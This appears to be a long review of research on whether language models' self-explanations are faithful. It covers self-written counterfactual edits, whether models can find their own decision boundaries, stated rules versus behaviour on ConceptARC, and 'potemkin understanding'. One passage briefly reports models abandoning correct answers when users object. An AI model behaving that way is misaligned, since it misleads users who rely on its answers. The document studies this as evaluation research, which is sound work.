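The published prompts include a sample review: "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." Suppose annotators had marked "dull", "predictable" and "failed to engage". In the baseline version, the sample edit describes the film as engaging, enjoyable and "pleasantly surprising". Five of the seven original words it changes or removes are in the marked passages, so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. In the version where the model lists the important words first, the edit replaces only "dull", "predictable" and "failed".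 All three are in marked passages, so the score is 1.

This score also rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.78. On film reviews, the average over the three versions rose from 0.33 for the smallest Llama to 0.50 for the largest, and from 0.30 to 0.59 for Qwen. On the other task, the largest models in both families scored about 0.50. So even for the largest models, around half of the changes fell outside the passages that people had marked.

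Kalyvas and colleagues take the rise as a sign that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. That conclusion depends on both measures. If an edit falls on marked evidence and also flips the label, there is some reason to think the model uses that evidence, but overlap alone shows much less. In the baseline version for film reviews, the smallest Llama put a third of its changes on marked evidence, but only 3% of its edits flipped its label.

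A high overlap is also not always desirable, because the measure can favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. Suppose a model classifies reviews only by the rating at the end, and annotators have marked the words of praise. A faithful counterfactual would change the rating and score 0, while one that changed the praise would score 1 and misrepresent the model.

### Asking for the reasons first

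The version in which the model first lists the important words is an example of this difference between looking right and being right. It had the highest overlap with human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and its edits stayed closest to the original text in 15 of the 20. Its overlap averaged 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the baseline.

Kalyvas and colleagues report that this version also flipped the label less often, but their detailed results only partly support this. When the model listed the words first, the average flip rate was 63%, lower than the 65% when the first two steps shared a conversation but higher than the baseline's 62%.

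The three largest Qwen models showed the clearest decline, with rates falling below the baseline on both tasks. On film reviews, the 32-billion-parameter model's flip rate fell from 92% to 82%, while its overlap with human evidence rose from 0.43 to 0.60. The flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 80% to 94% on the same task.

This is probably partly because the model is allowed to change only the words it has listed. If those words are sensible, its edits will be small and mostly where people would expect. But if its label also depends on something it didn't list, it can't change that, and the label may stay the same. The list may help a small model that would otherwise make aimless edits.

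Anyone who compared only the edited reviews of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen would probably have preferred the version that was wrong more often.

### A correct flip from a wrong answer

None of these flip rates uses the true label, so a flip can count even when the original answer is wrong. In another sample from the prompts of Kalyvas and colleagues, the paragraph is "An animal is running outside", and the question is whether it follows that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The sample answer is yes, which is wrong. The second step changes "an animal" to "a cat", and the answer in the third step is no.

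By the rules of the test this is a success, since the edit changed the label as intended. But the first answer was wrong if one takes the question literally. An animal running outside might be a horse, and even a dog need not be chasing a ball. The true label was "no" before and after the edit. (The answers would both be right if the question ran the other way, from the dog to the animal.)

Randl and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals can show whether a model has correctly "understood" its task. They can help, but only if someone also judges the edited texts. In one of their examples, a review ends with the complaint that the film's promising signs are "only hints", and Llama 3 changes this to "more than just hints". A reader can see that the edit reverses the reviewer's opinion, as it should.

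### Do larger models do better?

The studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong effect in models from 2024. Randl and colleagues tested only one pair of models from the same family, Gemma 1.1, and the larger model did far better on both tasks. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models from 2023 generally gave more faithful explanations, except in Falcon's counterfactuals.

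Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models do better, but their main table leans towards larger models, though not by enough to settle the question. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from the same family, for three pairs of models on six datasets. Of these 18 comparisons, the larger model had the higher flip rate in 12 and the lower one in five, and one was a tie. If size made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the larger model would win at least 12 of the 17 untied comparisons about 7% of the time.

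Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance. They tested newer and mostly larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from 2025. When they set no limit on the size of the edit, flip rates were close to 100%. o3 reached 100% on all three datasets, though its edits were far larger than necessary.

Differences in the model sizes each study compared explain most of the disagreement. Kalyvas and colleagues found a steep rise mainly among models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and the two Gemma models are also in that range. The smaller models that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested had about 7 billion parameters or more, where the curve begins to flatten on easy tasks. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion, and the rates were so close to 100% that a larger model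 could hardly do better.

The difficulty of the task also matters. At 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 had stopped improving on film reviews but still had 25 points to gain on judging whether one statement follows from another. On school mathematics, most models with 7 billion parameters or more were still below 10%. A flip rate near 100% on film reviews therefore does not reliably predict how the same model will do on a task with more possible answers, and a tester would have to measure the rate again for each new task.

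## Whether models know where their own decisions change

A model can reach a flip rate near 100% by rewriting each input so heavily that almost any classifier would change its label. Such edits reveal little about the original decision. In the heart disease example, lowering the patient's blood pressure from 135 to 110 may well change the label, but this is not much help if 130 would have been enough. To write a small counterfactual that works, a model has to know or work out roughly where its own label changes. In 2025, Mayne and colleagues tested whether language models can do this.

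### Mapping every decision in a small table

Earlier studies of self-written counterfactuals measured whether an edit flipped the label, but not how much smaller the edit could have been. To find the smallest successful edit of a film review, a tester would have to run the model on every similar review, and there are far too many. Mayne and colleagues instead used records with few enough features, and few enough values per feature, that a model could label every possible record.

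| Table | Features | Question | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age (17 to 96), education (24 levels) | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? | 80 × 24 = 1,920 |
| House prices | Floor area (20 sizes), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4), floors (1 to 4) | Does this house cost more than $1,500,000? | 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Age (11 values), sex, systolic blood pressure (8 values), cholesterol (11 values) | Does this patient have heart disease? | 11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 |

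The model reads each record as a few lines of text and chooses one of two labels. Its answers form a complete map of its decision boundary, the line between records with different labels. Continuing from each answer, the model then rewrites the record so that its answer would have been different. The researchers look up the rewritten record on the map to see whether the label changes and how far away the nearest record with the other label was. They don't need to ask about the rewritten record in a fresh conversation, as in the usual protocol, because the model has already labelled every record separately.

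The map contains only the model's own labels, so the experiment tests whether the model can predict its own decisions, even if it is wrong about American incomes.

The method is limited to small tables, because ten features with ten values each would produce ten billion records. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, because the smallest successful edit becomes harder to find.

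### Gower's distance and excess distance

To compare a change in age with a change in education, the researchers used Gower's distance. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/*p*) Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / (max *x*ₖ − min *x*ₖ), summed over the *p* features

Education counts by its position on the scale, and a change of sex counts as 1. The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for records at opposite extremes on every feature. If *x*\* is the nearest record with the other label, the excess distance of an edit is

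*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*x*, *x*\*).

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000, and changes the age to 46 to get the other answer. Ages span 79 years and there are two features, so the distance is (16/79)/2, or 0.101. If the smallest edit that works is changing the age to 34, its distance is (4/79)/2, or 0.025. The excess distance is 0.076, or 7.6% of the greatest distance in the table.

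Some of the closer records have a different education level. One step on the education scale adds a distance of (1/23)/2, or 0.022, slightly less than a four-year difference in age does. In the house price table, a difference of one bathroom counts as much as a difference of about 3,170 square feet. "Small" therefore means small by this formula, which may not match what a homeowner would call a small change.

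Mayne and colleagues averaged the excess distance over the edits that flipped the label. They also reported exact matches, the share of all records for which the model found a smallest successful edit.

### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

The study covered seven models: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model answered two kinds of request. The free request simply asked for a record that would have received the other answer. The minimal request asked for the smallest change that would do this, and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

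| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, free request | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Flip rate, minimal request | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Excess distance, free request | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Excess distance, minimal request | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exact matches, free request | 8.5% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| Exact matches, minimal request | 18% | 12% | 14% |

Across all models and tables, exact matches averaged 2.9% with the free request and 14.9% with the minimal one. No model combined reliable flips with small edits on any table. With the free request, o3 flipped its label every time, but its average excess distance was 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. With the minimal request, its excess distance fell to 0.02 or less, but its flip rates fell to 50%, 40% and 32%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest flip rate with the minimal request, 67% on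 income, but its rate on house prices was only 18%.

A model can do well on either measure alone without knowing where its decisions change. For example, when asked to raise a house's price above $1,500,000, it can always answer with the biggest house in the table. o3 did this in 46% of such cases, giving the house 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On heart disease, it chose the highest or lowest point in the table for 34% of its edits. In the income table, where earnings don't necessarily keep rising with age, Llama 3.3 often chose someone between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree.

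At the other extreme, a model could always make the smallest change available. This would flip the label only for records right next to the boundary, but every flip would count as an exact match. The results of the minimal request partly fit this pattern, since labels flipped for about 28% of records on average and slightly more than half of those flips were exact matches. The 14.9% therefore probably overstates how well the models could locate their boundaries.

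The low excess distances with the minimal request also exclude every edit that failed. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish an edit that stopped one step short of the boundary from one that was nowhere near it. Their maps of the income results, however, show more of o3's edits close to the boundary than of Llama 3.3's.

The trade-off did not depend on the exact wording of the requests. For Llama 3.3 on house prices, the researchers tried 20 versions of each request, and none produced edits that were both reliable and small. Replacing Gower's distance with three other measures barely changed that model's flip rates, which stayed at 100% with the free request and between 12% and 15% with the minimal one. Raising the temperature didn't remove the trade-off for any model.

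### Why the small edits miss

A model's edits might fail because small changes in the question's wording move its decision boundary, so that even a well-chosen edit could land on the wrong side. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking Llama 3.3 the income question in 50 different wordings, at a high temperature. Its labels were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the edits that originally failed, 91.4% also failed under all 50 wordings, so an unstable boundary explains few of this model's failures.

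The models may also have failed because they could not calculate the distance. In a separate test, each model was shown a house and four alternatives and had to pick the closest by Gower's distance. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The four models that were not trained to reason at length before answering scored between 58% and 72%, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their failures. But o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, and the smaller DeepSeek-R1 model scored 98.65% yet still flipped its label for only 11% of income records when asked for a minimal change.

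That leaves self-prediction, since a model that can compare distances still has to predict which nearby records would change its answer. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of the larger DeepSeek-R1 model's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. The traces often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system that the model could not examine.

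In one trace from the free request, the model had labelled a house of 8,000 square feet with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors as above $1,500,000. It reasoned that larger homes and extra bathrooms usually cost more. It considered 500 square feet, decided that this might be too extreme, and settled on 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors. The distance from the original house is about 0.41. The model did not consider how it would label a house of 6,000 square feet.

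The researchers then told the model to make such predictions by proposing an edit, imagining that it saw the edited record in a new conversation, and predicting its own answer. If it predicted a flip, it was to try a smaller edit, and otherwise a larger one. It had to consider at least five candidates and choose the smallest it expected to work.

The model followed the plan, but its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, about 30 of the 1,600 houses, while the excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033. Mayne and colleagues read the traces and report that the model's predictions were often wrong. In one trace, it reduced a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, leaving five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, and wrote that this "might be enough" to bring the price below $1,500,000. The trace contained no reason to think that the threshold lay between those two sizes.

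This trial suggests that the model was bad at predicting its own answers even when it tried. The evidence comes from one model and one table, though, and written reasoning may leave out some of what determines the answer. Mayne and colleagues did not systematically measure how accurate the predictions were, and they leave open whether the weakness is fundamental. They suspect that it comes from training, which rarely rewards a model for predicting how it would answer in another conversation.

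### Direction without distance

Even when an edit overshoots, it often moves in the right direction. o3 made houses bigger to raise their price, and the label did change. Someone can know which direction to move the features without knowing how far away the threshold is. In the earlier model, with weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 10, the smallest edit that brings the score to zero lowers the two features by 1.2 and 1.6. Someone who knew the weights but thought the score was 5 would lower them by 0.6 and 0.8, and the label would stay the same. Someone who thought the score was 50 would lower them by 6 and 8, which would flip the label but go five times as far as necessary.

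Some separate evidence suggests that models can report which features matter to them. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices on behalf of imagined people, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. The researchers estimated from these choices how heavily the model weighted each attribute, then asked it to report the weights. Before any training in making such reports, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But a model could produce such reports by retrieving a stored fact about its own preferences rather than by observing the decision as it happens, as *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out about a related experiment.

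A model may not need self-knowledge to change house features or film reviews in the correct direction. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could make the same edit to a house's features. An edit that changes every feature, like a complete rewrite of a review, also doesn't show which features the model uses. If a label depended on a shortcut, such an edit could hide the shortcut among the other changes.

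Edits that are too small to change the model's decision cause a different problem, because they make the explanation false. If a model predicts that lowering a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130 would change its assessment, but the assessment stays the same, a doctor who relied on the explanation could choose the wrong blood pressure target.

Measuring the threshold for a single feature is safer than asking the model for it. If the label changes only once between ages 17 and 96, a tester who knows the labels at both ends can find the threshold by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes at most seven more labels. The search takes longer with several features, but it does not depend on the model's ability to report its own thresholds accurately.

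### Newer models and related tests

All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. Later studies have tested parts of the problem on newer models, but they do not measure how much larger each edit was than the smallest successful one.

On ordinary text, Kalyvas and colleagues found high flip rates for the largest models, even though they had asked for minimal edits and their models were no newer. They also measured closeness as 1 minus the number of character or word changes divided by the length of the longer text. In the baseline version, the largest models scored between 0.77 and 0.88, which seems to contradict the trade-off.

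However, closeness compares the edit only with the original text. An edit that changes a tenth of a review may look small even if changing one word would have been enough. Closeness can also be high for edits that don't change the model's label. The smallest Llama scored 0.83 on film reviews when it first listed the important words, but under 4% of those edits flipped its label. Film reviews may also be easier, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" can move a review well past the decision boundary in one step, whereas a person's age has many possible values on either side of the boundary.

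In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, could write counterfactuals for their own decisions. The models decided whether two database records described the same thing, such as whether a record for a Nikon D850 camera matched one for a Nikon D750. They then edited the records in ways meant to change their decisions, and the researchers ran the edited records through the models again. How often the decisions changed varied with the dataset and the prompt, and dropped substantially on an artificial dataset with 105 text fields in each record. That fits the expectation that more features make the task harder, but the researchers did not measure whether the edits were as small as possible.

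One task in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) tests self-prediction without asking models to write edits. A model predicts whether a given change to a prompt will alter its most common answer, which is the judgement the DeepSeek model had to make about each candidate house. Some smaller and mid-range models beat their simple baseline predictors by more than several stronger models did, so general ability does not seem to guarantee this skill.

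*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their measured behaviour. When they were asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller models did. The models were predicting rates over groups of questions, so the results do not directly show how well a model knows which changes to a single input would change its label.

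A model's explanations can be useful even when it has poor knowledge of the threshold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour.

Models do much better when they can read the rule that made the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gave 20 language models the written rules of a system that had refused a request and asked them to explain the refusal. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. Either was enough to disqualify it. A small model mentioned only the assets, so if the family had reduced them, it would have been refused again.

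An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the decision. The five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave passing explanations for 92–99% of refusals that had several reasons. Reasoning before answering raised the pass rates of four other models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear benefit from such reasoning. When Arunkumar V removed the rules from the prompt, the pass rate of one strong model, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 97% to 58%. A model explaining its own labels is in a similar position, because its prompt doesn't state its rule either.

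This test is also more lenient because an explanation can pass by naming the right facts without saying what values they would need. Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models exactly what the person should change, then applied their advice. Between 25% and 34% of the explanations named facts that could have reversed the decision, but the proposed changes reversed it in only 17% to 21% of cases.

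## Stated rules and definitions compared with their use

A rule or definition stated in words covers many inputs, so it gives a tester more to check than a single counterfactual does. The tester can compare it with both the intended rule and the model's later behavior. The two comparisons can give different results, since a model may state a rule that relies on a shortcut and follow it, or state the intended rule and then fail to apply it.

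### Puzzles that ask for a rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, made the first comparison using ConceptARC, a collection of 480 grid puzzles. Its designers built the puzzles around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. As with the stars and moons, more than one rule can fit the examples, although the answer here is a whole grid rather than a class.

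ConceptARC is an easier relative of ARC, a puzzle collection that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure humanlike general intelligence. The best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a set of ARC puzzles. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 88% of a different set, and Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". Beger and colleagues doubted that the score alone could justify that description. They distinguish performance (the score) from competence (the ability the test's designers wanted to measure).

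The researchers tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each puzzle had an image version and a text version, in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In both versions, a model had to return the finished grid and the rule in words. For comparison, they used unpublished rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as images in an earlier study.

The team sorted the rules by hand. An "intended" rule captured the concept behind the puzzle. An "unintended" rule fitted all the examples but relied on something other than that concept, and an "incorrect" rule did not fit the examples. To check the grading, four people separately sorted 192 of the rules. Pairs of graders agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

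### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one puzzle, each example grid contains several coloured objects, and the rule is to remove the highest and the lowest. One human participant wrote almost exactly that. Claude's rule was also to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between. The graders counted both rules as intended.

Gemini, working from the text version, described a different procedure, which sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. This rule happened to fit every example, so it counted as unintended, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. A tester could use the rule to choose an edit, such as recolouring two shapes of equal size. Because the colour numbers are arbitrary, this edit should not affect which of the two disappears, but under Gemini's rule it could.

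o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects. This did not fit the examples, so it counted as incorrect.

An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, put them in ascending order and return the second smallest. This rule does not use the middle position, but it fitted the examples and produced the correct grid. Someone who checked only the grid would have concluded that Claude understood the concept.

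### Right answers from unintended rules

On text, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles without Python and 75.6% when it could write and run Python code, while people solved 73%. About 27% of the rules behind o3's correct answers with Python were unintended or incorrect, compared with about 32% without Python. The share was about 27% for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the graders could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, which were either missing or too unclear. If all of these rules had missed the intended idea, the human share of correct answers with unintended rules would have been 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, and the share is 9% if they are left out. The comparison also mixes two formats. People saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have used some of the shortcuts available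 to the models, such as sorting the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts on the text version, which nobody has tested. Their main claim does not depend on the comparison with people, because earlier researchers had taken high scores on this text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stood for colours. In one "above and below" puzzle, o3 had the colour with the larger number overwrite the other, which happened to be right in both examples. Other rules used a proxy for the concept. For puzzles about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude picked the colour whose cells filled the smallest share of their bounding box. Stacking puzzles had the highest share of unintended rules, at 71% of the rules that fitted the examples when the puzzles were given as text.

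Unintended rules do not all count equally against a model's understanding. For one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini tested whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The graders treated this as a local substitute for the idea of containment. But being connected to the edge is more or less what it means to be outside a closed shape, and a programmer might well write the same test. If understanding is defined only by behaviour, such a rule is a fault only if it gives the wrong answer on some grid. The rule about digits in ascending order clearly would. For other rules, the graders' verdict depends partly on how they think a person would state the rule.

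### Right rules and wrong answers

Accuracy fell sharply with images. Even with Python, o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles, Claude 6.9% and Gemini 5.8%. The models' stated rules were better than their answers. The table compares the two for the runs with Python. The shares of intended rules on text are calculated from the paper's breakdown of the rules behind correct and incorrect answers.

| | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
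|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Scoring only the grids would therefore overrate o3 and Gemini on text and underrate all three models on images. The underrating on images seems usually to have come from visual errors. In 49% to 77% of the image puzzles, depending on the model, the graders found errors such as a misjudged grid size or an object slightly out of place.

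On text, o3 solved 20 percentage points more puzzles than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude often found the intended rule but then made a mistake in the grid, while o3 more often reached a correct grid using a different rule. Some of Claude's mistakes were only in the formatting. Its accuracy on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids with, for example, extra brackets around the rows.

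### Do the rules describe what the models did?

All of this assumes that a stated rule reflects how the model reached its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even when the grid was wrong. The rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess. A model that wrote plausible rules but solved the puzzles some other way would probably have produced more mismatches, particularly on the puzzles it got wrong.

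This is good evidence that the rule and the grid are connected, but each rule had to match only one grid, which the model produced in the same response. The model could have found the grid first and then written a rule to fit it. ConceptARC has three test grids for each set of examples, so a tester could run a harder check by applying the rule a model wrote for one grid to the other two and comparing the results with the model's answers.

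The models often gave different kinds of rules for the same puzzle when they were run again. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. So a single stated rule is better evidence about the answer it came with than about what the model will do next time.

Beger and colleagues also tested the suspicion about digits directly, using a newer model and the original ARC puzzles. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark (0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark), which should not affect performance. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on the first ARC collection, and from about 23% to 13–17% on its harder successor. The researchers suggest that the model has overfitted to the digits and may be using numerical shortcuts. But the model may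 instead have had more training on grids of digits, which would lower its score on punctuation even if it used no shortcuts. Either way, part of its score depended on the use of digits as symbols, which is irrelevant to the puzzles.

### Keystone questions

Models tested on ConceptARC had to discover a rule. A language model can recite the rule for a well-known concept, but it may be unable to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked.

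Such a result is surprising because people usually take a good explanation as evidence of understanding. A teacher usually needs to ask only a few questions to be satisfied that a student understands haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

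Their formal version runs as follows. Let *X* be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function *f* that marks each string in *X* as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

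if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. But this guarantee covers only the interpretations in *F*ₕ. If a language model can have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

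Suppose that people either know a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-7-5, believe it is 5-8-5, or accept any three-line poem as a haiku. Asking whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is then a keystone, because only people who know the pattern will answer no. A program that answers no to every question would also pass, but someone designing the exam for people would not think to exclude that possibility.

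The argument is valid and has the same form as the problem with held-out test data. It doesn't establish which questions are keystones for people. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a correct definition is one.

### Defining a concept and then using it

They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and eleven were psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then set three kinds of task:

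- In classification, the model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- In generation, it wrote an instance that also met some added conditions. One prompt might require a piece about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity".
- In editing, it changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one.

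The "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classification rate is on a different scale. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 equal to chance. The models therefore gave wrong answers to about 27.5% of the classification questions. According to the captions, the other two rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The detailed results confirm this, since Gemini 2.0 has a generation rate of 1.00 in game theory with a standard error of zero, which is possible only if all its responses failed.

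Editing is a counterfactual test of the concept itself. In game theory, for example, a model had to change a game without a certain kind of equilibrium so that it had one, and a program checked the result. For the biases, the model added one line of dialogue to a Reddit post to introduce or remove a bias, and psychologists judged whether the line had worked. Unlike in the tests of self-written counterfactuals, the true label had to change, so a model could not pass by predicting its own mistakes. The edits also did not have to be minimal, a requirement that had caused much of the trouble with the tables of incomes and house prices. The overall rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

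The causes of failure probably differ between tasks. A generated game could fail because two payoffs were equal when the prompt had asked for every number to be unique, which is weak evidence about whether the model understands equilibria. The psychologists judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed every generation and editing task on the biases, yet it disagreed with their majority verdict on about 31% of the classification questions. Those questions used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Some posts may have been hard to classify, and the model may have understood the biases well enough.

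### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, though they did not give the tasks to people. The examples they chose to illustrate this claim are each persuasive, but they don't show how often people who recite a correct definition would fail tasks across the whole set.

Research on mathematics teaching suggests that people fail such tasks fairly often. Alcock and Simpson (2009), in *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification*, gave 187 first-year mathematics students at a high-ranking British university formal definitions of "increasing" and "decreasing" sequences and asked them to classify ten sequences. The definitions call a sequence increasing if no term is smaller than the one before it, and decreasing if no term is larger. A constant sequence such as 3, 3, 3 is therefore both, but about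 half of the students classified it as neither.

Only 29% of the students classified all ten sequences correctly, with the definitions in front of them. About 21% of their individual answers were wrong, which is close to the models' error rate of 27.5%. These results can't replace a proper baseline, because Alcock and Simpson had picked some sequences for their counterintuitive answers and the students had only just been introduced to the definitions.

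Good grades are not a reliable keystone either. Carlson and Oehrtman report that only 7% of students with an A in college algebra could give a correct example of a function whose output is always the same, such as *f*(*x*) = 5.

*Surprises from mathematics education research* (Asghari, 2026) reviews a study that tried to remove the influence of everyday meanings. Eight students had to decide whether various objects satisfied written definitions from group theory, which they could consult throughout. Even when an operation was unfamiliar, they fell back on familiar ones, such as multiplying out brackets. Researchers in this field distinguish the concept definition, which is the wording, from the concept image, which is everything a person associates with the concept, and people often answer from the image.

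People who state a definition correctly may still misuse it, so a correct definition is probably not a keystone. But there is better support for the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that people's misunderstandings are structured. Alcock and Simpson found that seven patterns of answers covered 142 of the 187 students, and several of the patterns had an obvious source, such as swapping "both" and "neither". A few sequences would be enough to identify most of these students' mistakes, whereas asking for the definition would not.

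Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and then tested the models on ten more classification questions. The results improved only modestly. If the models' correct answers came from a stable grasp of the concept, requiring more of them should have predicted their later performance better than it did.

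### Wrong or inconsistent?

A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept. They then showed each model its own examples in separate queries and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. If a model wrote something as a slant rhyme and later denied that it was one, they counted the two answers as incoherent.

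This score is also doubled, so the average of 0.22 means that the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, which both reason at length before they answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that failures to use a concept reflect inconsistent ideas as well as mistaken ones. That is clearly right for GPT-4o's rhyme, but across models, more inconsistency did not mean more mistakes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the least consistent but had the lowest failure rates in editing. DeepSeek-R1 was the most consistent of the seven models that did both tests, but it failed 52% of the edits. The incoherence test does not use the true label, so a model can pass it by making the same mistake twice.

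A second automatic test used the same idea on exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it then wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also graded versions of the answers to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. In one case, Claude answered correctly that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then graded its own answer as wrong. About 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and calls it a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But some of the unexpected grades may have been correct, because if a model failed to insert a real error, a grade of "correct" would be right but still counted as unexpected.

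### Later work on the gap

All models in these experiments date from early 2025 or earlier. Studies from 2026 still find models that can state what to do but then fail to do it, though the size of the gap depends considerably on the task and on whether the model reasons first.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needs an external tool with whether they then used one. It took the share of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracted the share in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, the difference was 42.6 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version that reasons first. Knowing when to use a tool is simpler than understanding a concept, and a difference near zero can also result from errors in both directions cancelling out.

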